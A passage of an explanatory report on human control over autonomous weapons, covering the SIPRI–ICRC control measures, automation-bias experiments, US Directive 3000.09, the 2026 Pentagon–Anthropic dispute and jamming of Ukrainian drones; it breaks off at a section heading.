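*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out practical measures for human control. It came from a joint project of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The report treats control as anything that reduces the user's uncertainty about what, when and where the weapon will strike, or compensates for that uncertainty. It says users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement and intent over each attack.

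| What the limit applies to | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Tanks as the only targets, a small search area, a short active time, automatic shutdown | A person or object can gain legal protection without looking any different |
| The surroundings | Exclusion zones at sea, fences and warning signs on land | Armies can rarely keep civilians out of populated areas |
| The human–machine interaction | Live video, a veto, an off switch, training | Jamming, slow links and wandering attention |

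The measures can partly substitute for one another. An army that expects jamming cannot count on an off switch, so it needs tighter limits on targets, area and time. Boulanin and colleagues think such limits may occasionally be enough without supervision when the targets are equipment, but that some human supervision or direct control is probably always necessary when the targets are people, since a soldier can surrender at any moment and limiting the search area does not help the weapon recognise this.

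An inspector could not certify a weapon once and for all, because how well it is controlled can vary with where it is used. Wood and colleagues likewise hold that whether an army may use a weapon usually depends far more on the context and limits of its use than on the machine itself.

Supervising armed drones takes more people than armies hope. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people. Twenty Kargus with a warhead each, like those that flew near İzmir in May 2026, would need 41, but STM used one operator. The formula is a rule of thumb and may not suit swarms, but the difference is large enough to question how much that operator could have supervised.

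### An illustrative calculation

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how far limits set before launch can replace a person who watches each attack. A drone's recogniser finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones as military. Its commander first lets it search a whole district with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, then confines it to a small area with the same 10 military vehicles and only 40 civilian ones.

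| Search area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Small area | 10 | 40 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Small area, nine hours of traffic | 10 | 940 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 50% |

The commander cuts the expected number of wrong selections from almost ten to less than one by drawing a smaller box. The last column is roughly the chance that a drone that has a single warhead and dives at the first match will hit a civilian vehicle.

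The third row adds time. If a road through the small area brings in 100 new civilian vehicles an hour, then over nine hours the drone sees almost as many civilian vehicles as it would have seen in the whole district, and most of the benefit of the smaller area is lost. Moyes's point that longer operation means less control can therefore matter as much as his point about area.

A human operator could reduce the errors in the district instead, but to get from 9.9 wrong selections to 0.4, they would have to reject about 24 of every 25 wrong suggestions while still approving the correct ones.

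The calculation rests on some assumptions that favour the commander. It assumes that someone has counted the civilian vehicles, which is hard behind enemy lines. It also spreads the 1 per cent error evenly, whereas real errors cluster. If the recogniser always mistakes one model of fire engine for a rocket launcher, a box around a fire station is more dangerous than the average suggests. Being lower than 51 per cent also does not make 4 per cent acceptable. In its November 2013 briefing, Article 36 asked whether an army may launch a weapon knowing that it will wrongly identify a certain percentage of targets. No percentage can settle that in advance, because the law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm of each attack against its military advantage.

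### Whether the person who approves really decides

Experiments on people advised by a machine show how far human approval can be relied on as a safeguard. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial pictures in a row for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

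In the first experiment, with 135 participants in a laboratory, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Its objections were random, and they made participants less accurate. After the robot disagreed, 54 per cent of identifications were correct in the laboratory and 41 per cent online, compared with 72 and 65 per cent of participants' first answers overall. Participants followed the robot to a similar extent when deciding whether to fire.

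The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and even a plain machine that answered through a text box changed people's minds in 65 per cent of disagreements. People's belief in the robot's competence mattered more. In the online experiment, participants rated its ability at the task well above their own, although nobody had given them any evidence of that ability.

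The participants were lay people doing a memory task, which Holbrook and colleagues stress does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. Once the symbol had disappeared, participants could not check which answer was right. They were also only about 50 per cent confident, on average, in the answers they later reversed, which makes deferring to a second opinion more reasonable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested future officers on a task with more to look at. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether the aircraft in ten pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. They worked under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, correct or incorrect at random, and the cadets could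 change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, where participants could check the features against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Judging by the counts, these are probably shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates are about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an AI that the researchers described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

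Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much more common failure than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. If the AI was right in about half of the trials, participants would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The measure counts people who did not change their answer, so it probably includes many who had already answered correctly.

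People can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that a person must always be able to overrule the machine would not have saved the passengers.

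The West Point results do not show that military training eliminated automation bias. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, and they took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the statistical model adjusts for this. They also took the survey in safety. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training was the cause.

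The two experiments measured slightly different things, but the gap between 58 or 67 per cent and 8 or 18 per cent is large enough to need explaining. The most likely reason is that Kahn's participants could check the advice and Holbrook's could not. That supports Article 36's demand for information more than its demand for a positive act, since all of Holbrook's participants made a deliberate choice to fire or hold fire.

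Expertise may also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine experiments that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so their results may exaggerate how readily a trained operator would defer to a machine.

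There is less evidence on time pressure, although targeting staff often work under it. Kahn and colleagues set time limits but did not report their effect separately. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. It is unclear what a worse error would mean for an operator who can only attack or hold fire.

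Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the small-area case calculated above, an operator would see about 24 correct suggestions for every wrong one, and might well have stopped looking closely before the wrong one came. Boulanin and colleagues quote a description of work on Patriot, an American air-defence system, as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

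Workload makes careful approval harder still. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If each of them has to judge many more suggestions, approval can become a formality. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon whose operator rubber-stamps its calculations is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. None of the definitions compared at the start would count it as autonomous, because a person formally approves every attack.

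### Whether the phrase is too vague

Critics complain that "meaningful" is undefined. Moyes replied that every alternative is just as open. Governments that chose "effective", "sufficient" or "appropriate" (the word the United States prefers in its own formula about human judgment) would still have to decide how much control that means. He offered the phrase as a way to organise a negotiation, not as its result. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the academics' committee that Sharkey and his colleagues had founded, praised the phrase's "constructive ambiguity", which let diplomats talk without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins, but thought it needed more precise content.

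The phrase is also ambiguous about what humans should control, which a better adjective than "meaningful" would not fix. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that this had become unclear because people had begun to drop Article 36's words "over individual attacks". Humans could be expected to control the weapon, its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. Harpy's crew, for example, controls the weapon but does not select the particular radar it attacks. Whether the crew controls the attack depends on whether a nine-hour search counts as one attack.

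Moyes's reply was good when governments were only beginning to talk, but it has weakened with time, because a phrase that every government can accept may hide their disagreement about every actual weapon. The SIPRI–ICRC scheme answers much of the complaint, since a treaty or national rule could specify target types, search areas and minutes of flight. Governments still have to agree on those limits, and more analysis of the word "meaningful" will not produce them.

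### Control by planners and commanders

Another objection is that the proposal puts too much weight on the moment of attack, when people exercise much of their control during planning. In a modern air force, analysts, lawyers and planners may work on a target for days before a pilot bombs the coordinates they supplied. The pilot may know very little about what is there. If that counts as human control, a commander who follows the same procedures before launching an autonomous weapon has arguably exercised as much. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep such weapons under meaningful control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Peter Asaro, by contrast, insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack.

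Israel's Lavender, software that helped to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, gives the objection some support. Early reports stressed that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that what mattered was the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept in an identification. If so, the most important human decision was setting that level, which happened before any operator looked at a name.

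Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between Roorda and Asaro. They agree that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that present procedures are enough, because tracing requires a commander who understands the weapon. Drawing on the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to consider before each launch, including how the weapon would perform in that battle area, whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Procedures can require a general to consider all this, but the general may not be able to.

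Boulanin and colleagues take a firmer position. They accept that control is spread over many people and stages, but argue that earlier decisions cannot replace measures at the point of use, where users have to judge a specific attack. A planner can be right about what a box contains when drawing it, but traffic can change its contents nine hours later, as in the third row of the calculation.

Article 36 also worries that armies could stretch the word "attack". The law requires human judgement on each attack, so an army could meet the requirement by counting more strikes as one attack. A general might approve a week-long "attack" on all enemy armour in a province. The expected civilian harm could look acceptable in total even if some of the individual strikes would have been unlawful. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* therefore insists that control must apply at the most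 basic tactical level, as well as in the plans above it. Moyes added that stretching the word would also weaken national weapons reviews, because reviewers would be judging a weapon by a standard that the weapon itself had loosened.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further than Roorda and propose replacing the concept of meaningful human control. The researchers, who are based in Australia and write about soldiers who work with robots, argue that the concept assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They also point out that the UN expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They expect the human role to shift from control to command as machines become more capable.

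The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Many Western armies also practise mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian methods. The commander states an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines, though they say several of its principles apply only partly.

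The charge of micromanagement fits Asaro's demand for a decision before each attack much better than it fits Article 36 or the SIPRI–ICRC scheme. Those two count limits set before launch as control, and a commander who sets a drone's target type, search area and active time is not micromanaging it.

The proposals conflict when an order leaves the choice of objective open. A lieutenant told to keep enemy armour from crossing a river before dawn may destroy a bridge, lay an ambush or wait. Armies can allow this freedom because a lieutenant understands why the order matters, can refuse to commit a crime, and can go to prison for committing one. A swarm of drones can do none of this, so its commander would have to make the necessary judgements in advance, for situations that nobody may have foreseen. Moyes reads the law as barring a machine from setting its own military objective without a person's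 authorisation. The swarm could therefore destroy the bridge only if a person had judged the bridge itself to be a lawful target, and a general statement of the commander's intent would not be enough.

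## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not use "meaningful human control" as its standard. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity* two days earlier, but the directive would already have been in draft by then.

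The policy was mainly a response to the risk of malfunction. Its stated aim, the Federation of American Scientists reported the following week, was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The causes of failure that the policy listed ranged from coding errors to enemy hacking.

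Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. Pentagon rules require officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had studied American opinion on these weapons, was then director of the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, and he called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It mostly clarified who did what, because developers had not always known whom to approach to start a review.

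The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it would not cover a sheriff's drone. It is also a policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Where the directive draws the line

The directive classes a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator can stop it. The directive calls autonomous weapons that an operator can stop "operator-supervised". A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the final dive.

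"Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on to a target only after launch. Their crews must use tactics that make the missile's seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose when it switches on. A missile that is semi-autonomous over an empty sea could therefore be hard to classify over a crowded strait.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for never specifying how narrow a "specific target group" must be. It infers from the directive's examples, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. The 2023 glossary confirms this by excluding general classes of target and even a particular model of tank. The glossary does not explain what happens when a formation breaks up after the operator has selected it.

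The directive does not apply to some weapons, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser. Lundgren and Wood correctly object that the American definition literally covers landmines, but because the directive excludes mines, this makes no practical difference to how the Pentagon applies the definition.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

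The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons. According to the primer, the human judgment that the directive requires means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander could exercise this judgment by studying an area, deciding that a drone is suitable and launching it. The drone could then choose what to attack.

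The directive does not require that a human always be in the loop, but Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice.

The directive also does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable because a sailor defending a ship against a missile has seconds to decide, while a planner attacking a bridge may have days. But it leaves developers and critics without a fixed minimum to check a design against.

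The directive's more detailed requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

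These rules resemble the limits on area and time that the Red Cross and SIPRI proposed, but the directive sets no maximum search time or tolerable error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so someone has to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

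Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before fielding, or making the weapon available for operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place.

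In the earlier review, officials check whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they expect training for crews, a complete legal review, results from tests against realistic countermeasures, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

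Formal development usually begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build early prototypes before asking for approval. An approval stops covering a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. If a drone were approved for attacking tanks in open desert, the Army would probably need a new review before using it against trucks in towns.

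The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only when the targets are equipment. An autonomous weapon that selected people as targets would therefore need both reviews, even if a soldier supervised it and its only task was to guard a base.

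The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply under a waiver.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

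### Two drones under the directive

A US Army drone that attacks armoured vehicles is semi-autonomous if an operator marks each vehicle and software only completes the dive. The Army has to test the drone, obtain a legal review, train the crews and document why the three senior officials do not need to review it.

If the operator only draws a box on a map and the drone picks an armoured vehicle inside it, the drone is autonomous. No exemption applies, because the drone is not defending a base or a ship and its warhead is lethal. The officials would want to know how it stays inside the box, what it does when its search time runs out, and how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. If satisfied, they could approve the drone, and nobody would have to look at the vehicle before it struck.

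| Weapon | Class under the 2023 directive | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives onto a vehicle an operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same drone with an added mode for finding its own targets | Autonomous | Yes |
| Searching drone whose operator can call off each attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy, if the US armed forces bought it to attack radars | Autonomous | Yes |
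| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

Just Security describes a case that falls between the two drones. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks and a commander selects it as the target, but when a swarm of drones arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm now has to search for individual tanks and cannot easily tell which ones were in the formation. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. If it attacked any tank in that area, it would in effect be attacking a class of target. A sensible answer, based on the directive's rule for homing missiles, is to treat the swarm as semi-autonomous only while the selected tanks are probably the only ones its sensors could find. The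 Pentagon has not said whether it reads the text that way.

A weapon's class can also depend on what its users intend. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate in a swarm. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If the armed forces intend to use the drone only in this way, it counts as semi-autonomous, however capable its software is. The chair of the UN talks used a stricter test, under which a system's capability matters more than its purpose.

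The directive partly closes this gap by forbidding commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it into one, without approval. But a unit whose radio links were jammed would have a strong reason to switch on any search function in the software.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, disagreed publicly about who should decide whether AI is ready for such weapons. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the armed forces for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. In a later court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said that from September 2025 the Pentagon had insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and that the company had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of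 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

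Parnell was describing what the department intended to do, not what the contract would have allowed. Neither US law nor the directive bans autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" would have included them.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department did so in March under two laws, which led to two court cases. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

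The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* sets out the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly built safety limits into its product.

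Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Claude or any other frontier model into an autonomous weapon, and such models are very different from the small recognition programs that run on drones. But Amodei's objection was about reliability, which senior officials are supposed to judge under the directive. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that those officials would see test results first, and that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to use a lawful weapon. Anthropic's supporters can answer that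 a developer knows much about how its model fails, and that nobody outside the government can check whether the reviewers have understood those failures.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the reviewers who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. He welcomed the September ruling, writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

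### New targeting doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

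This was a forecast and did not change the rules for approving weapons. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that started attacks while a person monitored it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If it was meant for attack rather than defense, it would need both senior reviews.

The doctrine also warns that commanders must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier automation says that it does not replace human thinking. The doctrine says that relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any.

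On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The update had to keep pace with AI and respect the chain of command. It also had to fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable and controllable systems. The memorandum does not specify which of the directive's safeguards, if any, count as unnecessary barriers.

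Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depended on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people saw this as a response to Anthropic.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that 90 days might be too short to analyse the risks, and that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that American forces depend on bases in other countries, and that a government might close them after an accident on its territory. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily tested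 weapon. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their soil, and whether the group buying autonomous systems had any staff working on civilian harm.

No revised directive was public in early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, since the memorandum did not require publication. The 2023 version remains the latest public one, and there is no public basis for saying what any update changed.

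Outside experts had proposed changes while the deadline was running. Just Security proposed a clearer limit on target groups. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the directive cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. A program that assigned targets to a hundred simple drones would then count as an autonomous weapon if it could select and engage those targets without a person. This change seems sensible, because each drone might only fly to coordinates it had received, and an official who examined only the drones would miss the program that chose the targets.

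### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the 12th combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs American military operations in a region or field. A four-star officer would lead it and bring together the services' separate work on drones and robots. The mission statement in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) refers to cheap "unmanned capabilities", most of which people could operate remotely, although the command's name suggests weapons that choose their own targets.

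The command did not yet exist in early December. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. Vincent reports that creating the command requires authorisation from Congress. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it without that authorisation if he notifies Congress. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander, and that the special powers over budgets and purchases that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate's armed services committee has proposed a similar command with more limited buying powers. Support in the House looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

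The project's effect on testing may matter more than the new headquarters. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon bought in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat can expose faults that a test range misses. But the 2023 directive requires senior approval before an autonomous weapon, including a prototype, enters operational use. The Pentagon therefore could not use a weapon's first combat mission as the test for that approval without changing the directive or obtaining a waiver. The directive is an internal policy, which is one reason critics want a statute.

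The reviewers may also have far more work. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office Gallego asked about, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, roughly 240 times as much. Much of the money would presumably buy remotely piloted and semi-autonomous drones, which need no senior review, but even a small share could give the three officials and their working group many more autonomous projects to review than before.

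### Review and testing compared with a ban

The best argument for the directive is that software changes faster than treaties. Reviewers can apply different standards to a ship's gun and to a drone that hunts tanks, and they can examine the drone again after a major update. If governments had banned both in 2012, they might have given up weapons that later proved safe. In 2018 the US government, which does not support a ban, argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Only testing can show whether a particular weapon does so.

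CSIS adds that armed forces that refuse to experiment with autonomy out of caution learn less about where it fails. This is a stronger argument for trials in exercises, which the directive already allows, than for quick deployment.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The directive allows offensive ones after approval, so its text does not support Just Security's reading that the armed forces do not currently authorise them. If the reviewers have never rejected a weapon, the public record does not show whether that is because developers propose only sound designs, the reviewers approve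 everything, or nobody has submitted one.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed test report would show an enemy how to fool the weapon. The Pentagon could still publish how many weapons its officials had approved, rejected or exempted without describing any of the weapons. The annual reports to Congress may contain such figures, but the reports go to committees, and the law does not guarantee that the public will see them.

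Testing and legal review still apply under the waiver, and Congress must be told. The directive's greater weakness is that the same department writes the rules, applies them and decides when to waive them, under a president who can order a rewrite in 90 days. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

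Testing also cannot settle the moral objection to machines that select people to kill. The argument that the technology is changing is therefore weaker against a ban on those weapons alone, since reviewers would still assess missile defences and tank-hunting drones.

Several members of Congress want to require a human role by law. MeriTalk describes a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would bar the Pentagon from using AI for lethal drone strikes without "explicit human authorization", and one from Adam Schiff that would give a human commander final authority over any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. These bills would come much closer to the rule that many people wrongly believe the directive already contains. Their effect on a drone that searches a box on a map for targets would depend on whether approving the launch counts as authorising the strike.

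## Terminal guidance on drones in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones use terminal guidance to finish an attack that a person has approved, often after the radio link has failed. The person still chooses the target but may be unable to stop the attack.

### Why drones lose contact at the end of an attack

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the camera picture to the pilot and the other carrying the pilot's steering commands to the drone. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies to drown them out. Russian units place jammers close to the equipment they most want to protect, so the noise grows stronger and the pilot's signal weaker as a drone approaches its target. A pilot may fly for ten minutes without trouble and lose the drone in the last few seconds.

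*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS (March 2025), lists other reasons why the final approach goes wrong. A drone that drops behind a hill or a building can lose contact even if nobody is jamming it. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, so the pilot steers towards where the target was. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

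Once the pilot has marked the truck, terminal guidance needs neither signal. It also takes less skill than flying the last stretch by hand. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such functions in half an hour to a day.

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming while keeping a human pilot. Each drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, which carries the picture and commands instead of radio. Such drones made up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had adopted fibre optics while Ukrainian industry concentrated on terminal guidance, and that fibre optics had proved far more effective. But the length of the cable limits how far the drone can fly.

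### A Bumblebee attack, step by step

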